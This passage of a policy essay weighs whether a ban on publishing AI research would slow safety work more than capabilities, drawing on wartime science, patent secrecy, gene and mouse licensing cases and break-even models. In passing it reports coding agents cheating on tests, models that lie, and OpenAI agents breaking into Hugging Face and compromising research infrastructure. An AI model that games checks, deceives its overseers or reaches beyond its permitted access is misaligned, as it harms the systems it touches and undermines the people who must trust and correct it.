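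The commenter expected such a package to increase capabilities, but wanted it anyway. They thought that in five years, a world where capabilities were six months further ahead and everyone could easily look inside their models, and did, would be better than a world with neither the extra six months nor the tools, though the six months are a guess. The comparison with PyTorch is also a little too favorable to interpretability. When PyTorch fails, a program usually crashes or a model doesn't learn, and the user complains. But an interpretability tool can give a wrong explanation that looks right, and thousands of users may not notice unless somebody checks it against other evidence.

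Checking safety research is easier when outsiders can take part. Wu and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders because Google DeepMind had released a set of them for its Gemma 2 models, and Jørgensen and Hansen could then correct part of the published conclusions. Other teams also found the gaps in the first two explanations of small networks trained on mathematical groups.

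DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025, so a company can find faults in the tools it uses without outside help. But if DeepMind had released neither its autoencoders nor these results, other groups would have had to train their own autoencoders to find the same faults.

### Newcomers

During the 2023 debate about publishing interpretability findings, an academic at the University of Melbourne argued that alignment research was unlikely to speed up by several orders of magnitude unless it recruited many academics and students. The academic's departmental colleagues were already publishing many papers at machine learning conferences. They might switch to alignment if it was interesting or high in status, but they would publish something either way. If they did switch, the academic expected them to choose topics that also help capabilities,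 but still thought this would be better than their current work.

Secrecy makes it very hard to recruit new safety researchers. A doctoral student needs publications to get a job, and has to read other people's papers before choosing a topic. Government laboratories recruit people for secret work, but they usually find them through work done in the open.

Researchers already in the field may also change what they study. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a LessWrong post from October 2023, argues that fear of speeding up AI had made alignment researchers withhold results and avoid promising topics. Much as in the tech-tree argument, researchers who avoid everything with implications for capabilities may avoid the work needed for progress on alignment.

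The post's main example is MIRI, which decided in 2018 to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its researchers were also cautious in conversation. One person quoted in the post said the worry was that Soares and Yudkowsky might have a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities, and that it would spread from other alignment researchers to OpenAI. This person later judged that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security) and hadn't had enough evidence for the theory. A commenter replied that outsiders can't tell who was right, because they don't know the secrets. The same problem would make it hard to judge a publication ban by its results.

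### Other developers, governments and the public

Publication lets companies use safety methods they did not invent. Christiano and his colleagues described reinforcement learning from human feedback in a 2017 paper, and AI developers now widely use versions of it. More recently, *The Verification Horizon* drew on safety research about reward hacking to design a monitor for coding agents. Without access to that research, the monitor's designers would have had to work out the problem themselves after their agents had started cheating.

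*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* raised the extreme version of this loss, in which an underground laboratory builds superintelligence without knowing the latest safety methods. If the draft agreement held, nobody would be training frontier models, so safety methods would be less urgently needed. Whoever eventually built superintelligence after the restrictions ended would still need them, but a slower way of sharing them than open publication might be good enough.

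Publishing a method doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* warns that if everyone worried about AI risk leaves the leading companies, the people still building the models won't want to read alignment research.

Governments and the public also need evidence they can inspect. Scher and colleagues based their case for restricting research partly on a published estimate of algorithmic progress, which other people could check and dispute. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is an alignment field with a long record of solving problems. If that record were secret, American and Chinese officials would each have to trust the other side's account of it, or rely on the few people with access to both. Because the tests and many of the models were public, Ren and colleagues could discover that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined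 mostly track general capability. Trusting a company's account of secret safety results might not be enough, because the company could mistake a more capable model for a safer one, or knowingly present it as safer.

### When the First World War divided science

These examples don't show how large the total loss would be. The best evidence for that comes from events that changed access to knowledge for some researchers but barely changed it for others.

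The First World War cut off scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Journals arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or included only one side. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the effects using lists of the world's university scientists and the contents of 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

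They first confirmed that knowledge had largely stopped passing between the enemy camps. Compared with citations to research from home, the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 percent. Citations to prewar enemy research did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite it. Paper titles from the two camps also became less similar.

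Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on enemy research to different degrees. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and before the war 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6 percent. After 1914 the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by 33 percent compared with that of fields like American biology. Italian physicists were among the most dependent scientists, and their output fell by an estimated 55 percent compared with that of a field that got all its frontier research from home. The results held up when the researchers allowed for war deaths and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

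Losing access to the very best research did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers, ranked by later citations, lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's best research had still not caught up by 1930.

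A complete publication ban could harm AI safety more than the war harmed these scientists, who could still read everything their own camp published and everything from before 1914. Iaria and colleagues also followed only people who had university posts by 1914, so their estimates leave out anyone who never started a career because of the split. A narrow ban would probably do less harm than the war did, since it would withhold certain findings rather than half the world's research. The comparison accounts for whatever the war did to all scientists equally, but perhaps not for every other difference between fields.

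### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the end of the war, the office had issued about 11,200 such orders, or one for about every 25 applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so how long inventors had been silenced, from months to years, usually depended on when they had applied.

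*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to estimate how longer secrecy affected later inventions. Officials picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading. Gross therefore compared each year's secret patents with public ones from the same year and technology class, and looked at how the gap between them changed from 1940 to 1945.

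Among patents from outside the government's wartime research programme, secret ones from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations in total. The difference came from inventions that followed within three or four years, and then it faded. Gross takes this to mean that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people did not permanently forget the secret ideas. He found no detectable effect for the programme's own contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with approved partners.

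Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Firms that received secrecy orders for a large share of their inventions in one area were more likely to stop patenting in that area, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without a government customer.

The policy did keep inventions secret, though. New technical words from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in books until the orders ended, when their use jumped. This supports the case for a publication ban, since it shows that a government can hold back thousands of technical ideas for several years in a market economy.

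Gross's figures may overstate the effect on AI safety research, because secrecy orders cost firms money as well as restricting information. A firm under an order got no patent and often couldn't sell its product. Du Pont's catalogues from 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents. Most safety researchers have no product to lose, although academics' careers do depend on publishing. But the figures may instead understate the effect, because nearly all the orders lasted about five years at most, and a halt on superintelligence might last for decades.

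### Celera's genes

In 2001 two groups published drafts of the human genome. The public Human Genome Project put its sequences online within a day of finishing them. Celera, a private company, restricted the use of genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research and publish the results, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and everyone knew this would happen by 2003.

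Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that the 1,682 genes under Celera's restrictions had an average of 1.2 publications each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes early. After correcting for this in several ways, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20 to 30 percent.

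Her cleanest comparison is among Celera's own genes, of which the public project released 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was released. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers a year, but scientists' knowledge of what the genes do stayed behind for the later group. The data are consistent with a year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year. If safety research works like this, keeping a finding secret for ten years sets back whatever depends on it by about ten years, even if everybody starts work the day it is released.

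Celera's terms were mild, particularly for academics, so a legal ban on sharing would presumably hinder research more. But nobody can develop a test for a gene without its sequence, while a safety researcher who can't read another team's paper can still study the model. Losing access to open models would be closer to what happened with Celera.

### DuPont's mice

In the last case, a field became more open. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of making genetically engineered mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use such mice had to get expensive licences and report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

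*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new mouse. About a tenth concerned mice covered by the agreements. Researchers who use a mouse customarily cite the paper that introduced it, so citations record its use. The study compared citations to papers on the covered mice before and after the agreements, with mice made by other methods, whose availability hadn't changed, as the control. Research using the newly accessible mice rose significantly. Williams, citing an early draft of the study, puts the increase at 20 to 40 percent.

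Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before, and they used many keywords that nobody had connected with it. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why. A laboratory that already had the mice could continue its narrow line of research, but a new one would not pay a high price to try an unusual idea that might not produce results. The 2016 version of *Of Mice and Academics* also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice.

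This case fits the argument about newcomers to alignment research better than the other cases do. But the papers about the mice were always public, and only the mice and the right to use them were restricted. Under a publication ban, outsiders might not even know that a result existed, so the loss should be larger than it was with the mice. On the other hand, scientists who took up Cre-lox mice may have dropped other mice, in which case the comparison exaggerates what science as a whole gained. Comparisons between genes have the same weakness.

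### Would safety research slow down by orders of magnitude?

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* asked whether safety research would "slow down orders of magnitude" under the ban. A slowdown of one order of magnitude means losing 90 percent of progress, and two means losing 99 percent. The table also gives the measured losses as percentages. For Gross and for Murray and colleagues, it converts a gain from openness into the equivalent loss from restriction, so a 40 percent gain becomes a 29 percent loss (1 − 1/1.4).

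| Case | What the researchers counted | Loss | Time needed for one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, restricted mice | Citations | 17–29% | 1.2–1.4 years |
| Williams, Celera's genes | Research and products | 20–30% | 1.25–1.4 years |
| Iaria and colleagues, American biochemists | Papers in leading journals | 33% | 1.5 years |
| Gross, patents from 1940 compared with 1945 | Citations | 39% | 1.65 years |
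| Iaria and colleagues, Italian physicists | Papers in leading journals | 55% | 2.2 years |
| One order of magnitude | | 90% | 10 years |
| Two orders of magnitude | | 99% | 100 years |

These losses are serious enough to stretch a ten-year research programme to between 12 and 22 years. Even 22 years would be a slowdown of 2.2 times, which is far less than tenfold.

However, none of these events stopped all exchange, so the estimates are not a safe guide to one that did. Iaria and colleagues assume that the loss doubles when dependence on foreign research doubles. For a field twice as dependent as Italian physics, this would predict a loss of 110 percent, which is impossible. Their method works within the range of fields they studied, and a laboratory that couldn't read any new results from outside would be well beyond that range.

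A ban could slow safety research tenfold if it also drove people out of the field. Suppose nine in ten safety researchers leave because they can neither publish nor get security clearance, and the rest work at 45 percent of their normal speed, like the Italian physicists. Progress would fall to 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5 percent of its former rate, a 22-fold slowdown. For a hundredfold slowdown at the same working speed, about 98 in 100 would have to leave. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is only right if everyone contributes equally, but the people who stayed might be the best ones. A government that took over the work might also hire more people than had left. The MIRI commenter who pointed to classified military science expected something like this, and noted that such work includes subjects as remote from weapons as category theory and Conway's Game of Life.

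A ban on all AI publication could plausibly slow safety research tenfold if no large public programme replaced the work it shut down. A slowdown of several orders of magnitude would require almost all safety researchers to leave the field, and there is no evidence that they would. Whether even a twofold slowdown is acceptable depends on how much the ban would also slow capabilities research.

### A ban that reaches only some safety research

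The draft agreement would forbid sharing only Banned Research. Most safety papers, such as those on deception tests or new jailbreaks, would probably fall far outside that category. A commenter on *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* imagined a similar division, in which the public could read about capability evaluations but not model architecture, and could still experiment on tiny models.

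If a tenth of safety research fell under such a ban and lost 55 percent of its output, the field would lose only 5.5 percent. This assumes that the banned tenth is no more important than the rest and that nobody else needs its results. Both assumptions are doubtful. Big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks are likely to be useful for capabilities too, so the ban would fall heavily on the best work. Access to the best work mattered most in the First World War. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* warned that publishing only part of alignment research may not be enough, because the unpublished part may be essential. If the other nine tenths of safety research depended on the banned results as much as American biochemists depended on Germany, they would lose 33 percent, and the total loss would be about 35 percent.

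A narrow ban might also grow. During the Second World War, any one of four agencies could get an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to end the order early. An official wrote in 1945 of a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave orders in place. One agency's records list 4,837 orders, of which only 311 ended early. The American law that replaced the wartime system limits each order to a year unless an agency renews it, and lets inventors appeal. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 secrecy orders, about one for every 5,000 of its 5.8 million applications. Peace accounts for much of the difference from wartime, but the later system still shows that officials can use secrecy powers sparingly for a long time.

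A narrow ban could also help safety research. The Melbourne academic wanted to draw colleagues away from capability papers, and a ban would make many of those papers illegal to publish. Machine learning researchers who still needed to publish would have good reason to move to topics that remained open, including most of AI safety. The firms in Gross's study similarly moved away from technologies where they had received secrecy orders. Some of those firms had nothing else to turn to and stopped patenting altogether, and some AI researchers would likewise leave for another field. But there are far more capability researchers than safety researchers, so even if only a small share of them switched to safety, they could make up for a loss of 5 percent, and perhaps for one of 35 percent.

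## Would a ban slow capabilities more than safety?

A ban that reduced safety research output by a third could still be worth having if it slowed capability research by more, because the ban's value depends on how much safety work researchers can finish before anyone builds dangerous AI.

### A break-even model

Suppose that dangerous AI is *T* years away without a ban, and that a ban cuts the speed of capability progress by a fraction *c* and the speed of safety progress by a fraction *s*. Dangerous AI then arrives after *T*/(1 − *c*) years. In that time, safety researchers do as much work as they would have done in *T*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*) years without the ban. The ban therefore multiplies the safety work done before dangerous AI arrives by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*), which is above 1 only if *s* is smaller than *c*, whatever the value of *T*.

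With *T* = 5 years and *c* = 20 percent, dangerous AI arrives after 6.25 years.

| Loss of safety progress (*s*) | Safety work done in time, in years at the old speed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.25 | +25% |
| 5% | 5.94 | +19% |
| 10% | 5.63 | +13% |
| 20% | 5.00 | none |
| 35% | 4.06 | −19% |
| 55% | 2.81 | −44% |
| 90% | 0.63 | −88% |

The 5 and 35 percent rows use the two rough estimates for a narrow ban. The 55 percent row uses the loss that Italian physicists experienced in the First World War, and the 90 percent row represents a tenfold slowdown.

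The model leaves out several things, including safety work that researchers have to do in sequence and that extra people can't speed up. For example, nobody can find out in three months whether a monitoring method still works after a year of use. For work like this, the extra 1.25 years could be valuable even if many researchers left the field, as long as somebody carried on with each step. Soares argued in 2022 that alignment research needs more of this serial work than capability research does. If he is right, the model understates the value of delay.

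The model also treats the two speeds as independent, but safety researchers now use AI models as assistants. Slower capability progress would leave them with weaker assistants for longer, so *s* would rise along with *c*. Safety work also helps only if the people who build the dangerous system know about it and use it.

### How much frontier progress depends on published research

A publication ban would not by itself stop anyone from buying chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its running list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The ban could slow only the other source of progress, better methods, and only to the extent that developers learn those methods from publications.

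In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these sources using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, from its training compute, release period and developer. The effect of the release period is the progress shared by all developers, and the effect of the developer is the "secret sauce" of the title.

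Progress from shared methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods account for ln 7.5 / (ln 7.5 + ln 5,000) = 2.0 / (2.0 + 8.5), or 19 percent, of the two combined. If a ban had removed all progress from shared methods and changed nothing else, *c* would have been about 19 percent.

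That estimate could be too high, because developers also share methods without publishing them. Staff change jobs, people gossip, and several companies may have the same idea at the same time. The equation counts all of this as shared progress, but a publication ban would stop only part of it. The estimate could also be too low, because Mertens and colleagues take Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model of their first period. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was stronger and used far more compute, in March 2023. Starting from a weaker model exaggerates the growth in compute. If the true growth was 100-fold, the share from shared methods would be 30 percent.

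Their data also end in March 2025, and frontier developers have since come to rely more on research they keep internal. They seldom publish methods that improve their best models, though several still publish safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how strict this secrecy is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For the results that matter most at the frontier, commercial secrecy already does much of what a publication ban would do.

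METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more compute for their experiments. This disagreement matters little for a publication ban, since the AI assistants and the experimental compute are both inside the company.

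Tadepalli uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour can be human or AI and compute is what researchers use for experiments. If a ban forced a company to spend a fifth of its research labour rediscovering things it would otherwise have read, software progress would fall to 0.8^0.55, or 88 percent, of its former speed. The effect on overall progress would be smaller, because growth in compute also contributes. If methods improve threefold a year, roughly the low end of the estimates in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and compute grows fourfold, methods account for ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4), or 44 percent, of progress. The 12 percent loss in software progress then becomes a loss of about 5 percent overall. Halving the company's experimental compute would cut software progress by more, 27 percent. Tadepalli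 concludes that his analysis favours restricting research compute.

| Assumption about a publication ban alone | *c* at the frontier |
|---|---|
| It removes all shared progress, and compute grows 100-fold | 30% |
| It removes all shared progress, and compute grows 5,000-fold | 19% |
| It removes half of shared progress, and compute grows 5,000-fold | 10% |
| It diverts a fifth of research labour to rediscovery | 5% |

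The lower half of this range seems more plausible at the end of 2026, because frontier developers publish little and now use their own AI models for much of their research. In that case, a narrow ban that slowed safety research by 5 percent would help slightly or make no difference, while one that slowed it by 35 percent would do harm, even with the highest value of *c* in the table.

The strongest reason to expect a larger *c* is that averages can miss rare breakthroughs. Most of the measured efficiency gains came from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, and both came from published papers. Google would probably not publish the transformer today, but a university group might publish something as important. Stopping one such paper could matter more than all of a ban's other effects. A ban would also gradually shrink the supply of new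 capability researchers, who learn the subject from papers and courses. That effect would take years to reach the companies, so it would do little if dangerous AI is close.

On the other hand, secrecy could make companies race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several labs that compete to be first to advanced AI. If they all publish everything immediately, any lab's research moves every lab forward equally. Each of *N* labs then has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and doing more research doesn't improve its odds. Keeping research private gives each lab a reason to speed up. Companies today are very far from publishing everything immediately, so a ban would remove only whatever restraint their remaining sharing provides. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that less publication always means slower progress.

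Companies can also redirect their resources when a rule blocks one line of work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning work it tracked, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute. A developer that could no longer use outside papers would likewise shift its compute to other work.

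### Chinese and open-weight developers

Companies behind the frontier depend more on methods developed by others. Many of them are Chinese, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download. They have less compute, so they have to get more out of each operation. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and shared and private methods contributed about equally. A publication ban could therefore eliminate up to half of the progress of a developer that advances mainly through efficiency.

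But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes other ways for these developers to keep up, such as having their own ideas, copying the ideas of frontier developers, or training on the outputs of frontier models. Training on outputs seems to help most and can reduce the compute needed by several times, though probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. It requires access to the rival's model rather than to its papers. In biology, a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

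Frontier developers could cut off that access as well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed people in the field about models good enough to do AI research, and half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves. Together with a publication ban, this could leave followers far behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also accepts that secret innovations could slow followers substantially, but in its model followers still catch up in the long run as long as the whole field shares some progress.

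A longer lead might help safety, since the leading company could slow down without losing its place, and fewer organisations would be close to building dangerous AI. But the first dangerous system would probably come from the frontier, where the ban would have less effect. Many outside safety researchers also experiment on open-weight models such as Gemma and Qwen. If those models improved more slowly, the researchers would be studying systems less and less like those at the frontier.

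Frontier developers still follow the academic literature, and DeepSeek has published training methods that others adopted. If only the United States banned publication, American companies could still read Chinese papers, while Chinese companies would lose whatever help they still get from American papers.

### How many people each side has

Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His figure for technical safety in 2022 was 300. If the field has kept growing at that rate, there are nearly 800 technical safety researchers now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff in 2025, some of whom work on safety. Tens of thousands of other people do machine learning research in universities and smaller companies.

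A ban that applied equally to capabilities and safety research would probably slow safety research more. A frontier developer has hundreds or thousands of researchers who can share results with each other every day. Safety researchers are fewer and work in many small organisations, so more of what they need to know comes from outside their own organisation. This difference favours a narrow ban over a broad one.

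Headcounts are also becoming a poor measure of research effort. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI's follow-up report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents are much worse at some kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed about three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. People still choose the research priorities. But a company that can add agents whenever it has the chips needs fewer outside colleagues, and most safety organisations can't afford agents on the same scale.

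### A ban inside a treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines the publication ban with caps on training, controls on chips and a ban on the research itself. This makes *c* much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason to expect a larger *c*. If the biggest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress too.

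Suppose the whole package cuts capability progress by 90 percent. Dangerous AI that was 5 years away would then be 50 years away. Even if secrecy slowed safety research by 55 percent, researchers would do 22.5 years' worth of work before it arrived, compared with 5 without the treaty. The break-even condition is easy to meet as long as the treaty works.

Slower safety research would still prolong the halt. If the world needed 20 years' worth of safety work before ending it, the halt would last 20 years at the old speed but 44 years if research slowed by 55 percent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, and people would go without them for another 24 years. The treaty would also have to survive longer. If we assume, for illustration, a 3 percent chance of collapse each year, it has a 54 percent chance of lasting 20 years and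 a 26 percent chance of lasting 44. So even if the treaty works at first, slower safety research makes it more likely to collapse before the safety work is done.

If the treaty collapses, its net effect depends on how much safety work researchers did while it held and how much closer dangerous AI came in the meantime. If secret research and better chips bring dangerous AI *g* years closer, and the treaty reduces safety research by a fraction *s*, then after *D* years the world has gained (1 − *s*)*D* years' worth of safety work and lost *g* years. This is a net gain only if *D* is greater than *g*/(1 − *s*). If *g* is 2 years, the treaty has to last 2.2 years when *s* is 10 percent, 4.4 years when it is 55 percent, and 20 years when it is 90 percent. Restrictions on safety research therefore do the most damage when a treaty fails early.

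A ban could also end too abruptly for anyone to catch up on safety. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a country that breaks a slowdown treaty when large data centres and AIs as good as human experts already exist. It argues that a delay of days in stopping such a country could be fatal. Safety methods would help only if the people running the data centres already had them. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, partly to avoid this situation, but the November 2026 figures from OpenAI and METR suggest that little time is left.

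Whether other countries join also affects *c*. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. These figures are for a full halt, so a publication ban in one country would gain less time.

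### Do safety researchers need stronger models?

In September 2023, Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that pausing AI would make alignment research worse. Engineers seldom get a complex system right the first time. They build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would break this feedback loop, she wrote, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align fairly well.

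Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. In her view, most of this work achieved little, and some of it spread misleading ideas. She expected a new pause to stall progress again and let plausible but false speculation become accepted because nobody could test it. She also expected safety research to require government approval in case it advanced capabilities, which would slow it down as drug regulation slows medical research.

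Belrose was writing about pauses on development, and a publication ban alone would not stop companies from building stronger models, so her argument applies mainly to the treaty. It has held up well in one respect, because models stronger than GPT-4 have failed in ways that GPT-4 could not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If development had paused in 2023, researchers would not have had these failures to study.

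The same events weaken the argument against stopping now. In 2019, researchers had hardly anything to test their ideas on, but they now have models that cheat on tests, lie and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models. Interpretability researchers are even further from running out of material. They have not fully explained even very small networks, and many of their most informative experiments used models thousands of times smaller than frontier models. As a small example, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July incidents, and most of the Astra-class experiments it ran between July 20 and August 6 were intended to test safety and security improvements.

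Researchers would still be unable to answer some questions. They can study how people might supervise superhuman AI by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but they can't confirm that the results carry over. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would also keep them from training a new frontier-sized model from scratch with a safer method, unless they got an exemption. In the break-even model, *s* would start fairly low under a treaty and rise as researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models. Belrose's objection therefore seems much weaker against a five-year halt than against a forty-year one.

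Belrose also feared that better chips would accumulate during a pause and produce a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Chips were doubling in performance per dollar every 2.5 years, so after ten years they would be 16 times better. If compute otherwise grows fourfold a year, that is two years' worth of growth. By this measure, a ten-year pause would still gain eight years, minus any time safety research loses to secrecy. But the two years' worth of growth would arrive almost at once, and Belrose was mainly concerned that sudden change would give people less time to notice and correct problems. The draft agreement's restrictions on chip research are meant to prevent this jump, whereas most of the proposals she was criticising had no such restrictions.

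### A secret project that wins

According to *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, the most obvious danger is that a ban changes who builds superintelligence without stopping it. If the chance of disaster depends on who builds it first and how carefully they work, an underground laboratory could be much worse than today's leading companies.

A short calculation shows when the risk of a secret project winning should count against a ban. Let *r*₀ be the chance of disaster without a ban, *r*₁ the chance of disaster if a secret project wins, and *p* the chance that a ban leads to such a win. If nothing else can go wrong under the ban, it reduces the danger when *p* × *r*₁ is less than *r*₀. For example, if *r*₁ is 95 percent, the ban reduces the danger when *p* is less than *r*₀ / 0.95.

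| Chance of disaster without a ban | The ban helps if a secret win is less likely than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 90% | 95% |

So the objection is serious for people who think disaster is fairly unlikely, but nearly irrelevant for Yudkowsky and Soares. How serious it is can also depend on what one means by disaster. One commenter on the post put the chance of literal extinction on the current path at 10 to 30 percent, but gave 90 to 95 percent for either extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives with only a tiny part of the future.

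Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to training compute, which is hard to hide in large amounts. On that evidence, a small underground group would be very unlikely to win an AI race in secret while governments controlled the chips, unless it found a radically more efficient method. A state that hid a large data centre would be a more dangerous rival. Under a publication ban without controls on chips, a company could legally do the same research and keep the results to itself, so it would have no need to go underground.

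Under a narrow ban, a secret laboratory could still read everything published before the ban and most safety papers published afterwards. It would lose access to new results that help both safety and capabilities, which may include the best safety findings. A state project might steal those results, but it would presumably try to steal the capability results first.

### A race before the ban

Governments would need time to impose a treaty, so companies would know about it in advance. The post predicts that some would race even harder to finish first, as they would if they feared losing to a competitor.

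In the break-even model, suppose that governments announce a ban two years before it starts, with *T* = 5 and *c* = 20 percent. If companies keep their usual pace until the ban, they make two years' worth of progress before it starts and need 3.75 years for the remaining three, so dangerous AI arrives after 5.75 years instead of five. If they work 20 percent faster during the two years before the ban, it arrives after 5.25 years, which removes two thirds of the delay. Working 30 percent faster removes all of it. A treaty that nearly stops progress could still delay dangerous AI despite a speedup like this, but only if it began well before companies reached dangerous AI.

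Companies may not be able to speed up much before a ban took effect. They are already increasing their spending on compute three- or fourfold a year, and they can buy only as many chips as factories make. A credible ban would also frighten investors, because the data centres they were paying for might soon be restricted. A rush is more likely if companies expect a ban on publishing alone, because their chips would keep their value, but they would also have less reason to hurry.

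### How long a secret lasts

A ban slows research only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Public-key cryptography is a well-known example. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and it now protects most internet traffic. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974, and GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

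Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the United States without knowing about this, published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, so the public did not learn who had been first for more than 20 years. But the general idea stayed secret for only about six years, and the methods for two to four. Only a handful of people outside government were working on the problem at the time.

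Rediscovery is probably faster in AI, because far more people are looking and they can get hints from products. GCHQ had released nothing from which outsiders could have learned that the problem had a solution. Epoch AI recounts that several other developers produced similar models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Knowing that something works can be enough to make other teams work on it seriously. Such hints would continue under a publication ban as long as companies could sell new models, but a treaty that stopped new frontier models would end them. AI agents that can try thousands of ideas would speed up rediscovery further.

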